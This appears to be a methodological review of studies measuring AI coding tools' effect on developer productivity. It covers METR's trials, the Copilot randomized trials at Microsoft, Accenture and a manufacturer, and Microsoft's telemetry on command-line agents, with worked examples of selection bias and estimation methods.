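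Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of their AI-barred tasks. This can make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer forecasts that every task will take two hours by hand, but half need one hour and the other half need three, and AI halves these times. If the developer finishes every task, the average is 120 minutes without AI and 60 with it, a saving of 50%. If the developer abandons the three-hour tasks when AI is barred, the average without AI falls to 60 minutes and the saving disappears. Adjusting for the forecasts would not help, because they are all the same.

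For the developer who finished no AI-barred tasks, the data contain only times with AI and nothing to compare them with. If the regression has no separate baseline for each developer, as in the first trial's main estimate, these times would make AI look slower if the developer usually takes longer than forecast, or faster if the developer usually takes less time.

In the first trial, developers failed to complete nearly the same number of the tasks they had committed to in each condition. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* lists seven such tasks with AI barred and six with AI allowed. Developers deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task proved too hard, and told METR that the AI condition was not the reason.

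Even finished tasks may not be comparable. Some developers told METR that their code quality, or the number of tests and amount of documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI. If AI leads developers to write tests they would otherwise skip, the AI-allowed tasks contain more work and the trial understates the time saved, but it overstates the saving if they check AI's code less carefully than their own. METR did not report which was more common, so the direction of this bias is unknown.

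Lijo argues that a time saving means little without a measure of quality beside it, and proposes a break-even cost:

break-even cost of a defect = minutes saved per task / extra defects per task.

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through 3 extra defects per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra defect takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later. Smaller savings are much easier to erase. The new developers' 4% saving on a two-hour task is about 5 minutes, and the same 3 extra defects would erase it if each took more than about 160 minutes to deal with.

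### Timing work done alongside agents

Agents make it hard to measure how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes giving an agent instructions for task A, works on task B for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. Task A took 60 minutes from start to finish but only 20 minutes of the developer's work. If it would have taken 50 minutes by hand, AI either lengthened it by 20% or shortened it by 60%, depending on which time is counted.

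Reporting the full 60 minutes understates the saving because it counts 40 minutes twice, once for each task. Reporting 20 minutes is right only if running the agent did not slow down the work on task B. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of what people do while an agent runs, suggests that it often might slow such work down. Participants who turned to something else described having to monitor two things at once, because the agent could finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. They had only one assigned task, and running several agents probably divides attention further.

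If the distraction adds 10 minutes to task B, those minutes result from using AI on task A but are recorded under task B. When task B is AI-barred, this makes AI look better than it should, because the 10 minutes are left out of the AI-allowed time and added to the AI-barred time. Parallel work can therefore bias the estimate in either direction. METR judged time-recording problems to be less severe than selection, but considered the times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

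The two tasks together took an hour, but it is unclear how to divide that hour between them, and a trial that randomizes individual tasks requires that division. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone the same single task, making a model-training script run faster, and a budget of eight hours of active human time. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Nobody had to give up AI, but this also means the pilot measures the gain from a better model, not the gain from having AI at all.

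### How much the withheld tasks could matter

A simple formula shows how far withheld tasks could move the result. Let w be the share of a developer's work that the withheld tasks make up, measured by the time the work would take without AI. Then

overall saving = (1 − w) × saving on submitted tasks + w × saving on withheld tasks.

If a developer has work that would take 100 hours without AI, they might submit 80 hours of it to the trial and withhold the other 20. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the submitted tasks, which is the estimate for new developers, and half the time on the withheld ones. With AI, the submitted tasks take 76.8 hours and the withheld ones take 10, for a total of 86.8. AI therefore saves about 13% overall, more than three times what the trial would measure.

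Neither w nor the saving on the withheld tasks is known. The table keeps the 4% saving on submitted tasks and varies both.

| Withheld share of no-AI time | Withheld tasks take 20% longer with AI | AI saves 25% on them | AI saves 50% | AI saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| 20% | −1% | 8% | 13% | 21% |
| 40% | −6% | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The 90% column matches the developer who expected AI to turn 20 hours into 2. If developers are wrong about where AI helps, the overall saving is smaller than the measured one and can become a loss, as the column for slower tasks shows.

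METR's survey measured the share of developers who withheld tasks (30% to 50%), not the share of work they withheld, so w can't be calculated from it. If 40% of developers each withheld half their work, and all developers had equal amounts of work, w would be 20%. If that same 40% each withheld a tenth, w would be 4%.

Counting tasks would not give w either. Suppose a developer has ten 2-hour tasks and one 20-hour task, and withholds only the long one. That task is 1 of 11 but takes half of the total time. If AI saves 4% of the time on the short tasks and 90% on the long one, it saves 47% overall. METR argues that the bias is limited because selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, but this argument is weaker if the missing tasks are long.

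Sampling error affects the estimated overall saving about as much as these assumptions do. With w at 20% and a 50% saving on the withheld tasks, the ends of the new developers' confidence interval give overall savings of 3% and 22%. Under the same assumptions, the returning developers' 18% saving becomes 24%, or 30% if the calculation starts from Lijo's 25%. Lijo's figure suits the formula better because the formula adds up hours, which gives long tasks more weight.

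### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR considers it likely that its estimate is a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. For withheld tasks, the formula gives the condition for this to hold. The overall saving exceeds the measured one by

w × (saving on withheld tasks − saving on submitted tasks),

which is positive only if AI saves proportionally more time on the tasks that developers keep back. Developers don't need to know how much time AI saves, but they do need to know roughly which tasks it helps most.

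The first trial offers some support, since AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings. But that evidence comes from averages over groups of tasks. Lijo calculates that the trial's data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of individual tasks.

The second trial's data allow a similar check. A blogger, TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, first estimated a 6% speedup for the whole sample, using what appears to be METR's own regression. TFD then divided the tasks according to the forecasts that developers had made before the random assignment. One group contained the tasks that developers expected to take at least 60 minutes longer without AI than with it, and the other contained the rest. The regression let the effect of AI differ between the groups:

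log T = α + β₁·AI + β₂·G + β₃·(AI × G) + δ·log F + ε

G is 1 for tasks with a large forecast saving and 0 for the rest, and the other symbols mean the same as in the first trial's regression. The effect of AI is e^β₁ − 1 when G is 0 and e^(β₁ + β₃) − 1 when G is 1. TFD found speedups of 12% for tasks with a large forecast saving and 5% for the rest.

METR's claim would lead us to expect this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. TFD first tried the raw difference between forecasts, got odd results, and then experimented before choosing the 60-minute threshold, deliberately favouring a larger gap. TFD gave no measure of uncertainty, but METR's intervals imply a standard error of about 0.06 in log time for the whole sample. The difference between two equal halves has a standard error about twice that, 0.12, and an uneven split usually makes it larger. The gap between 5% and 12% is only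 about 0.08 in log time, so it could easily be chance.

The threshold also does not separate long tasks from tasks that suit AI. A task that a developer expects AI to shorten from ten hours to nine counts as a large saving, but one expected to shrink from 60 minutes to 10 does not. The data also include only tasks that a developer was willing to do without AI, so the reanalysis cannot show how AI affects the tasks that nobody would submit.

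If the withheld tasks were like those in TFD's 12% group, the overall saving would be only 5.6%, assuming w is 20% and AI saves 4% on the submitted tasks. For the overall saving to reach 13%, AI would have to help far more on the withheld tasks than it did on the most promising group TFD found in the data.

TFD also estimated the effect for each developer, and the largest speedup was 25%. The highest of several dozen noisy estimates is usually partly due to luck, although TFD's model reduces this by pulling extreme values towards the average. To adjust roughly for selection, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, that the missing tasks had the higher speedup of the 60-minute group, and that the missing developers resembled the one with the largest speedup. This gave a speedup of 20%. TFD chose the assumptions to favor a high number and did not present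 the result as a best guess.

Developers' reasons for withholding tasks also weaken the lower-bound claim. One participant told METR that working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, a comparison that is about comfort as well as speed. Comfort also mattered to some developers in the first trial, even though it measured a slowdown. If developers withhold the tasks they find tedious or daunting, AI might save no more time on those tasks than on the rest.

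Two of the trial's other problems, less careful checking and unrecorded distraction, would exaggerate the saving. Even if every bias understated it, the method would give too low an answer only on average, so the saving for these developers could still be below 4% because of chance. METR's claim that 4% is a lower bound is therefore a reasonable guess about the direction of the error, but not an estimate of its size.

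The claim also depends on which tasks it covers. The developer who avoided submitting 20-hour tasks might never have spent 20 hours on them before AI. If so, the 18 hours that AI saves on each one count towards uplift on new tasks but not on old tasks, and may be worth much less than 18 hours of ordinary work.

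## Trials at three companies: randomizing access and leaving use to the developer

METR randomized individual tasks, so its results depended on which tasks developers were willing to submit. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the task themselves, as the earliest experiments did. They can also give the tool to randomly chosen developers and count everything they produce over several months, as three companies did with GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023. Copilot was then a coding assistant, not an agent.

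### Experiments with a fixed task

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 95 freelance programmers had to write a small JavaScript web server as fast as they could. A random 45 of them got Copilot. Pay ranged from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group took 161, a saving of 55.8% (confidence interval 21% to 89%).

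Only 35 people in each group completed the task and the survey, so the averages leave out a quarter of the participants. If the slowest people without Copilot gave up, the true time saving was larger than measured. Participants in both groups guessed that Copilot raises productivity by about 35%, which was too low. METR's participants overestimated the benefit of AI, so self-reports can be wrong in either direction.

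Google tested a task closer to office work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 of its engineers to add a message-logging service to ten existing files, and gave half of them three AI features in their code editor. The engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes and the others 114, a saving of 16%. Adjusting for the engineers' seniority and other characteristics raised the estimated saving to 21%, with an interval from a 40% saving to a 3% slowdown.

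When everyone does the same task, developers can't withhold tasks or choose ones that AI does well, but the result depends on which task the researchers choose. Both experiments used code that was new to the participants and a goal precise enough for automatic tests to check. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that real work often has no obvious or definitive solution. METR's participants, who knew their code well, were slower with AI.

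### How the companies assigned Copilot

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an anonymous Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. The analysis covers 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs. The companies ran the trials to decide how widely to adopt Copilot, and shared the data afterwards. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs two of the six researchers.

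Microsoft began its trial in September 2022 with 1,746 employees, mostly in the United States, and offered Copilot by email to a random half. It randomized some people individually and others by team. Only 8.5% of the offered group signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. By then Copilot was becoming well known, and developers in the control group were asking for it. Microsoft gave them access in April, earlier than planned. By January 2024, 64% of them had adopted it, compared with 76% of the offered group.

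Accenture's trial started in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia, 61% of whom were offered Copilot. These developers also got training, and their managers encouraged them to use the tool. Adoption leveled off at just over 60%. The control group gained access in December, and 24% of it had adopted Copilot by the following April.

The manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers within about six weeks and randomized only the date of each team's invitation. The period for comparing teams with and without access was therefore very short.

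In all three trials, some people with access never used Copilot. A few people in the control groups got access before the rest of their group, including about 0.5% of Microsoft's control group, who needed it for related products.

### From an offer to the effect of adoption

Suppose a company offers an assistant to 100 randomly chosen developers but not to another 100. Over a month, the offered group completes 1,040 pull requests and the control group completes 1,000. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the difference between the groups as assigned, regardless of who used the assistant. Here it is 0.4 pull requests per developer, or 4%.

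Now suppose that 50 people in the offered group adopt the assistant and 10 in the control group get hold of it anyway. Because the assignment was random, about 10 people in the offered group would also have found a way to get it without an offer. The offer therefore changed the behavior of only 40 people. If it made no difference to anyone else, those 40 people account for all 40 extra pull requests, or one each. In general,

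effect of adoption = intention-to-treat effect / difference in adoption rates,

which here is 0.4 / (0.50 − 0.10) = 1 pull request a month. This is an *instrumental-variable estimate*. The random offer is the "instrument", a source of differences in adoption that has nothing to do with what the developers are like.

Comparing users with non-users could give a very different answer. If the 50 developers in the offered group who used the tool averaged 12 pull requests and the 50 who didn't averaged 8.8, users would look 36% more productive, mainly because busier developers had chosen to use the tool.

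The estimate covers only the people whose adoption the offer changed, not the 10 who would have adopted anyway or the 50 who refused. Cui and colleagues point out that this could raise or lower the result. Junior developers who still read every email might respond most and also benefit most, or the offer might attract people who write little code and have little to gain. At Accenture, some developers may have adopted Copilot to please their managers.

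The calculation also needs several assumptions:

- The offer affects output only by leading people to adopt the tool. Accenture's training and encouragement could break this rule if they made people work differently in other ways.
- Nobody refuses the tool because of the offer when they would otherwise have sought it out.
- One developer's access does not change another's output. This is doubtful when colleagues review each other's code, although randomizing whole teams helps.

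If being offered the assistant affects output other than through its use, even a small effect can greatly bias the instrumental-variable estimate when few people adopt. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the intention-to-treat effect on pull requests was 3.9% and the instrumental-variable estimate was 22.2%, which implies an average adoption gap of about 18 percentage points. If the offer had raised output by 1% other than through use of the assistant, the estimate would have been almost 6 points too high. At Accenture, where adoption was faster, the intention-to-treat effect was 9.4% and the instrumental-variable estimate was 18.7%.

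None of these four figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. Dividing by the adoption gap increases the estimated effect and its standard error in the same proportion, so it adds no evidence that the tool works.

The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of availability across everyone to whom an employer offers Copilot, including those who ignore the offer. The instrumental-variable estimate is the effect of availability among developers who adopt Copilot because of the offer. It does not measure the effect of using Copilot on a particular task, because adopters still decided when to use it, and Cui and colleagues counted them as adopters from their first use onwards even if they later stopped.

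Developers in the control groups may also have used AI tools such as ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, partway through Microsoft's trial. METR, by contrast, barred all generative AI on its control tasks.

### The 26% estimate

Cui and colleagues estimate that adopting Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by 26.08% (standard error 10.3 percentage points; 95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 46%). The table shows the estimate for each company, with standard errors in brackets. It also shows difference-in-differences estimates from the same data, which do not rely on the random offers alone.

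| Company | Estimate from random offers | Weight in pooled estimate | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27.4% (12.9) | 64% | +7.6% (2.5) |
| Accenture | +17.9% (18.7) | 30% | +52.7% (9.5) |
| Manufacturer | +54.0% (42.6) | 6% | +1.7% (2.5) |
| Pooled | +26.1% (10.3) | 100% | +6.2% (1.7) |

The pooled figure gives more weight to more precise estimates. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but has only 6% of the weight, because its teams differed in access too briefly to give a precise estimate. The result is therefore mostly a finding about Microsoft, and it is weaker evidence than readers might expect from a sample of 4,867 developers.

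Pull requests are also rare and uneven. Before the trials, developers in the control group completed 0.86 a week at Microsoft and 0.13 at Accenture. An 18% increase at Accenture is therefore about one extra pull request per developer per year.

The 26% also depends on how the researchers weighted the weeks. They gave most weight to periods when adoption differed most between the groups, such as March 2023 at Microsoft. This is reasonable because weeks in which both groups use Copilot equally contain little information about its effect. But without the weights, the pooled estimate is 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, which could easily be due to chance. Nobody had registered an analysis plan before the trials, so the choice of weights is a reason for caution. If Copilot's effect changed over time, the weights also determine which period the estimate describes.

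Accenture had started another trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, the estimated effect on pull requests was −39%, with a standard error of 37 points, and the records of who used Copilot were incomplete. Including this trial lowers the pooled estimate to 21%.

The difference-in-differences estimates are much more precise, but they may be wrong. They are far below the randomized estimate at Microsoft and far above it at Accenture. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that selection works in different directions at different firms. The evidence for that is not strong, since the randomized estimates are so noisy. At Accenture, a version of the difference-in-differences model that assumes proportional effects gives 23%, close to the randomized result, instead of 53%.

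### Junior and senior developers

Only Microsoft supplied data on seniority. Adopting Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 40% among junior developers and 7% among senior ones. The estimates were 39% for newer employees and 13% for those who had been at the company longer. Neither difference is statistically significant. Longer-serving employees were also more likely to try Copilot and then abandon it, which pulls down their estimate because they still count as adopters.

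The difference is clearer in the intention-to-treat results, where an offer of Copilot raised pull requests by 13% among junior developers and lowered them by 8% among senior ones. Part of this gap may reflect who adopted the tool. But the fall among senior developers is odd, since they were free to ignore the offer. They may have spent more time reviewing their junior colleagues' extra pull requests. If so, their colleagues' use of Copilot affected their own output, which the instrumental-variable method assumes does not happen.

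The fixed-task experiments do not establish who gains most. Peng and colleagues found signs of larger time savings for less experienced programmers. In the Google data, senior engineers gained slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Free choice of tasks and the pull request count

Randomizing access by developer solves the problem that undermined METR's second trial. Developers didn't have to submit a list of tasks, so they had no reason to hold any back. Those with Copilot could plan months of work around it and take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and the control group could also choose its tasks freely. The estimates therefore include the effect of task substitution, which METR's design largely leaves out.

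The drawback of this design is that the two groups may have done different work. The researchers counted pull requests, and a pull request that fixes a typo counts as much as one that adds a major feature. In one week, a single Microsoft account recorded 892 pull requests, presumably through an automated process. Cui and colleagues argue that norms within a company keep the typical size of a pull request fairly stable, which is plausible over a few months. But Copilot could change what people choose to submit even if the norms stay the same.

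The total value of a developer's pull requests is their number multiplied by their average value. If the number rises by 26% and the average value falls by 10%, total value rises by 13% (1.26 × 0.90 = 1.13). A 21% fall in average value would cancel the gain.

Pull requests may have gotten smaller in the trials. Commits rose by 13.6%, about half as much as pull requests, which implies about 10% fewer commits per pull request. But developers may simply have committed less often, and both estimates are too noisy to rule out no change in commits per pull request.

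Developers may also have neglected work that the count of pull requests leaves out. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* cites research in which access to Copilot led developers to shift effort from project management to coding. If that happened in these trials, some of the extra pull requests replaced other work, and the count overstates the gain in value. The count could also understate the gain, for example if Copilot led developers to write more thorough code within each pull request.

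In Google's trial, Paradis and colleagues found a 21% saving in the time spent on a task, which allows 27% more tasks per hour. They note that their result is in line with the 26% increase in the company trials. But Google timed only coding, while the companies counted output over whole working weeks. For a developer who spends half the week coding, a 21% saving on that half would allow only about 12% more pull requests, if each one still needs the same amount of other work. The larger increase in the company trials could come from a greater saving per hour of coding, more hours spent coding, smaller pull requests or chance.

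Measures of quality gave mixed results. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, which could mean better code or just smaller changes that were easier to approve. At Accenture, developers compiled their code much more often, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%. They may have been accepting suggestions and compiling to see whether they worked. Even good code may not reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies this problem with later tools.

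### Trials of newer tools

These results are for Copilot as it was in 2022 and 2023, so they are not estimates for agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) classes the tools in the Peng and Cui studies as first-generation. Evidence on agents in everyday work often comes from observed rather than randomized adoption. For example, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) analyzes a rollout at Microsoft.

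In August 2026, Bennett and colleagues ran a one-day randomized trial of newer models with employees of an Indian IT services firm (*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, 2026). Their registration lists 6,806 employees, about 5,000 of whom they expected to attend. They randomly assigned participants to work without AI, with Copilot running Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model, or with Copilot and a choice of Haiku or the larger Sonnet and Opus models. The registration does not specify whether participants could use Copilot as an agent and contains no results yet.

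This trial returns to set tasks, which are 14 features to add to an application whose code has never been online. The researchers dropped any candidate task that the strongest model solved at its first attempt. That leaves more room to study how people and AI work together, but it removes the tasks on which AI would probably save the most time. The measured benefit may therefore be smaller than on a representative set of tasks, much as it was when METR's developers withheld the work best suited to AI. The firm also took away the AI tools that participants already had. People who rely on AI may do worse without it than if they had never used it, which would make the benefit look larger.

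## Telemetry from Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

In early 2026, many Microsoft engineers began using two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which take typed instructions in a terminal window. Murphy-Hill and two Microsoft colleagues used the company's telemetry to study who adopted the agents and how their output changed. They estimate that adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents. Nobody randomized access this time, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the researchers predicted what adopters would otherwise have done.

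### Who could use the agents, and who did

Some divisions and individuals had Claude Code from late 2025. GitHub released Copilot CLI to the public on February 25, 2026, but Microsoft's engineers could use a preview before that. The study treats January 5 as the start of the rollout because internal use began to grow quickly around then. The study period ends on April 29, shortly before Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose Claude Code. All the engineers had already had GitHub Copilot in their code editors for years, so the study measures the effect of adding command-line agents to existing AI tools, not the effect of having AI at all.

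Telemetry recorded who used each agent and on which days. The researchers linked these records to personnel data, code reviews and merged pull requests, so they knew who could have adopted an agent but did not. The records don't show which pull requests an agent worked on.

The analysis of adoption covers only Copilot CLI and excludes engineers who had access to Claude Code. Colleagues' behavior was the strongest predictor of adoption. If more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used Copilot CLI in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of starting were 216% higher than if none had. This would raise a 2% weekly chance of starting to about 6%. Murphy-Hill cannot tell whether people copied their colleagues or similar people work together.

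Adopters also tended to be busier beforehand. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. Once they tried it, they had 31% higher odds of keeping it, defined in the study as using it on at least 5 of the first 14 days. Heavy users of Copilot in the editor had 83% higher odds of trying the CLI than people who had never used the editor version, but somewhat lower odds of keeping the CLI. A simple comparison with non-adopters would therefore overstate the agents' effect.

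### Predicting what adopters would have done

For the main estimate, the researchers compared engineers who used either agent between January 5 and 11 with similarly active engineers who never used either. The adopters had all merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout. The researchers randomly split the non-users into ten groups and fitted a statistical model to the 461 days before the rollout, relating adopters' daily output to that of the ten groups. They then used the model to predict adopters' output for the next 115 days, a prediction economists call a *synthetic control*.

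Suppose adopters had always merged 1.3 times as many pull requests as non-users. If non-users merge 0.5 a day in February, the prediction for adopters is 0.65, and an actual figure of 0.8 counts as a 23% gain. A holiday that slows everyone down lowers both the prediction and the actual figure, so its effect cancels out.

The estimated gain was 24.0% (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers excluded engineers with unusually high or low output. They report that the estimate stays positive without this filter, though its size may change.

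As a check, rerunning the model with a false rollout date of October 6, 2025 gave an estimated effect of −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%), so adopters were not already pulling far ahead in the autumn. This is reassuring about the model, but the check cannot detect anything else that raised adopters' output at the same time as they adopted the agents.

Using non-users as the comparison group may also exaggerate the effect. An engineer who got a big coding project in March and tried an agent for it would leave the group, while one whose workload stayed light would remain. The group's later output would then underestimate what adopters would have produced without the agent.

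### When a busy month triggers adoption

People may start using an agent because a suitable project begins, their workload rises or their colleagues start using one. Any of these can produce a false effect. Suppose a developer merges 10 pull requests in a normal month and 16 in a busy one, with or without an agent. Each developer in the comparison group merges 10 every month, so the estimated effect is the adopter's change in average output.

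| What happens | Three months before adoption | Three months after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One busy month, with adoption at its start | 10, 10, 10 | 16, 10, 10 | +20% |
| Three busy months, with adoption at their start | 10, 10, 10 | 16, 16, 16 | +60% |
| Three busy months, with adoption after the first | 10, 10, 16 | 16, 16, 10 | +17% |
| Adoption just after an unusually quiet month | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 10, 10 | +11% |
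| No busy months, but the agent really adds 20% | 10, 10, 10 | 12, 12, 12 | +20% |

Only the effect in the last row is real. An *event-study plot* can help tell these cases apart. It shows the gap between adopters and the comparison group in each month before and after adoption, relative to the usual gap before adoption. If the line is flat before adoption, the parallel-trends assumption is more believable.

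The plot would reveal the late adopter and the quiet month, because in both cases the line moves before adoption. The single busy month would also look suspicious, because its effect disappears after a month. But three busy months that start with adoption would look just like a large, lasting effect. A level line before adoption shows that the groups moved together in the past, but the method assumes they would have continued to do so without adoption.

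At Microsoft, the adopters in the main estimate all used an agent in the same week, so a plot of their daily output by calendar date works much like an event study. The gain lasted almost four months, which is evidence against short bursts of work as the explanation. The company's rollout also influenced when engineers adopted, so the timing did not depend only on their workloads. Long projects that began in January could still bias the estimate. Since adoption spread among colleagues, adopters are probably concentrated in certain teams, and one product launch could raise the output of many of them at once. Murphy-Hill acknowledges that the method does not remove such shocks.

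Demirer and colleagues give some idea of how large the timing problem can be. They studied developers on GitHub, who were more likely to adopt a coding tool during a spell of activity. They therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They then applied the same method to two tools without AI. In the first week, the estimated effect on commits was 137% for GitHub Pro, a paid account, and 413% for Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different machines. The GitHub Pro effect faded, but the Docker effect settled at 23%. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as an upper limit on the lasting bias.

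A bias that large would explain nearly all of Microsoft's 24%. The bias is probably smaller at Microsoft, because its sample consists of people who were already merging code as part of their jobs. The typical Docker adopter made fewer than two commits a week in public projects, and one new project can multiply such a low number.

### People, periods and tasks

The researchers also compared each engineer's output in weeks with and without an agent, using a regression of this form:

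log(expected pull requests) = αᵢ + τ_w + effect of the number of days of agent use

Here αᵢ is a separate baseline for each engineer, called a *developer fixed effect*, and τ_w is a separate adjustment for each week. How much these terms help depends on what developers select.

*Selection of people* means developers who use agents differ from those who don't. Developer fixed effects remove differences in output that stay constant over time, such as those due to skill or role. As with difference-in-differences, the estimate still applies only to adopters.

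*Selection of periods* means that the same person uses an agent more in busy weeks. Developer fixed effects cannot remove this, because they give each person a single baseline for busy and quiet weeks. The weekly adjustment removes only what affects everyone, such as a public holiday.

*Selection of tasks* means that developers do different work in weeks when they use an agent, such as tasks that are easier to delegate and quicker to merge, and neither term accounts for this difference.

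Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days of use, than in weeks when they did not use one. But days of use partly reflect how many days an engineer worked. An engineer who opens a useless agent every working day and merges one pull request every two days would have four days of use and two pull requests in a four-day week, but two days of use and one pull request in a two-day week. Output would double with use even though the agent did nothing. Murphy-Hill also treats the pattern as an association, because heavy-use weeks may contain lighter tasks.

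The same caution applies to the comparison between the two agents. Output was 25% higher in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and 11% higher in weeks when they used Claude Code, but they may have used the two for different work. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI.

In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) accounted for busy weeks more directly. They studied 16,223 Microsoft engineers who used Copilot in their editors between February and December 2025. They dropped weeks with less than ten hours of computer activity and controlled for the hours spent in coding software and web browsers. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest Copilot weeks than in weeks without it. When they measured use in days instead of interactions, the figure rose to 54%. They describe days of use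 as largely a proxy for days spent coding, which gives reason to distrust the 50% figure for command-line agents.

An engineer's Copilot use predicted only 1% to 2% more pull requests from teammates, so busy periods shared by a team, such as deadlines, probably explain little of the gain. Using Copilot in programs such as Word and Teams predicted almost no extra pull requests, so general enthusiasm for AI is a less likely cause. The gain was largest for pull requests that touched seven or more files, so engineers were probably not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

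Task selection is harder to rule out. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours hunting an obscure bug without Copilot and completes one pull request, then spends 20 hours the next week building routine features with Copilot and completes three. Coding time is the same in both weeks, so the regression attributes the two extra pull requests to Copilot. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that easier tasks could explain some of their result.

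They also argue that controlling for coding time makes their estimate conservative, because it hides the time Copilot saves. For the number of pull requests, the same control can bias the estimate upward. If Copilot lets an engineer finish the same pull requests in five fewer hours, the regression predicts about 10% fewer pull requests for the shorter time, so it shows a gain of about 11% even though the engineer's output hasn't changed.

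### Usage records and traces in the code

Researchers outside a company usually have to infer AI use from traces in public code. One trace is a *commit trailer*, a line at the end of a commit message that may name an agent as co-author. Another is a configuration file such as CLAUDE.md, which contains instructions for Claude Code.

Developers can turn trailers off or keep configuration files private. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) report in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that over 40% of projects with some trace of an agent have no trace of one in their commits. A configuration file also doesn't prove that anyone uses the agent. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* that 63.6% of projects with Claude configuration files had commits by Claude. A search for Anthropic's bot account alone found only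 3.3% of the Claude Code commits they detected by combining several methods.

The true number of commits made by AI is rarely known, but *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models made all 2,778 commits. Only 28.4% of them carried an agent's name, mainly because early sessions ran under the human developers' accounts.

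Missing so many users usually makes AI look less effective. Suppose 50 of 100 otherwise similar developers use an agent and merge 12 pull requests a month, while the other 50 merge 10. The true effect is 20%. Now suppose traces identify only 12 of the users, or 24%, about the share of autonomous-agent users that Demirer and colleagues could identify from public activity. The supposed non-users are then 38 users and 50 real non-users, who average 10.9 pull requests. The measured effect is 10%, half the true one. In general,

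measured gap = true gap × (share of users in the AI group − share of users in the comparison group),

which here is 2 × (1 − 38/88) ≈ 1.1 pull requests.

The problem gets worse as agents spread. If 90 of the 100 developers use agents and traces identify 22 of them, the measured effect is only 2%. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in at least 72% of projects created after August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. Few of the remaining new projects are likely to be free of AI. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing against data from the previous year.

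The formula assumes that users who leave traces are like those who don't. If developers leave the trailer on successful agent work but rewrite failed attempts and commit them by hand, the failures count as human work and AI looks more effective than it is. Adoption dates can also be wrong. If a developer starts using Claude Code in January but adds CLAUDE.md in March, the "before" period includes two months of assisted work, which makes any gain look smaller. If the developer adds the file on the first day of a new project, the initial burst of work can look like an effect of the agent.

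Ignoring these gaps can lead to a wrong conclusion. In *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026) studied two AI software projects whose monthly merged pull requests had grown about 20-fold. They concluded that the growth was overwhelmingly human-driven because bot accounts had submitted less than 0.2% of the pull requests. But this method counts an agent's pull requests as human if the agent works through a developer's account. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the projects' records cannot show whether AI wrote the code.

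Microsoft's usage records avoid most of these errors. But they cover only two agents, so a developer counted as a "non-user" may have relied heavily on Copilot in the editor.

### How the 24% compares with other estimates

The studies that Murphy-Hill considers closest, which also have subscription or usage records, found increases in merged pull requests from a few percent to over 60%. Much of this range reflects what each study compared. Demirer and colleagues estimate an 11% increase in pull requests from autocomplete and 65% from agents that work alongside the developer. Heilman and colleagues compare an engineer's weeks of heaviest use with weeks of no use, so their 40.5% should be higher than an average over all of an adopter's weeks. Microsoft's 24% is such an average, and it covers only what the new agents added to existing tools.

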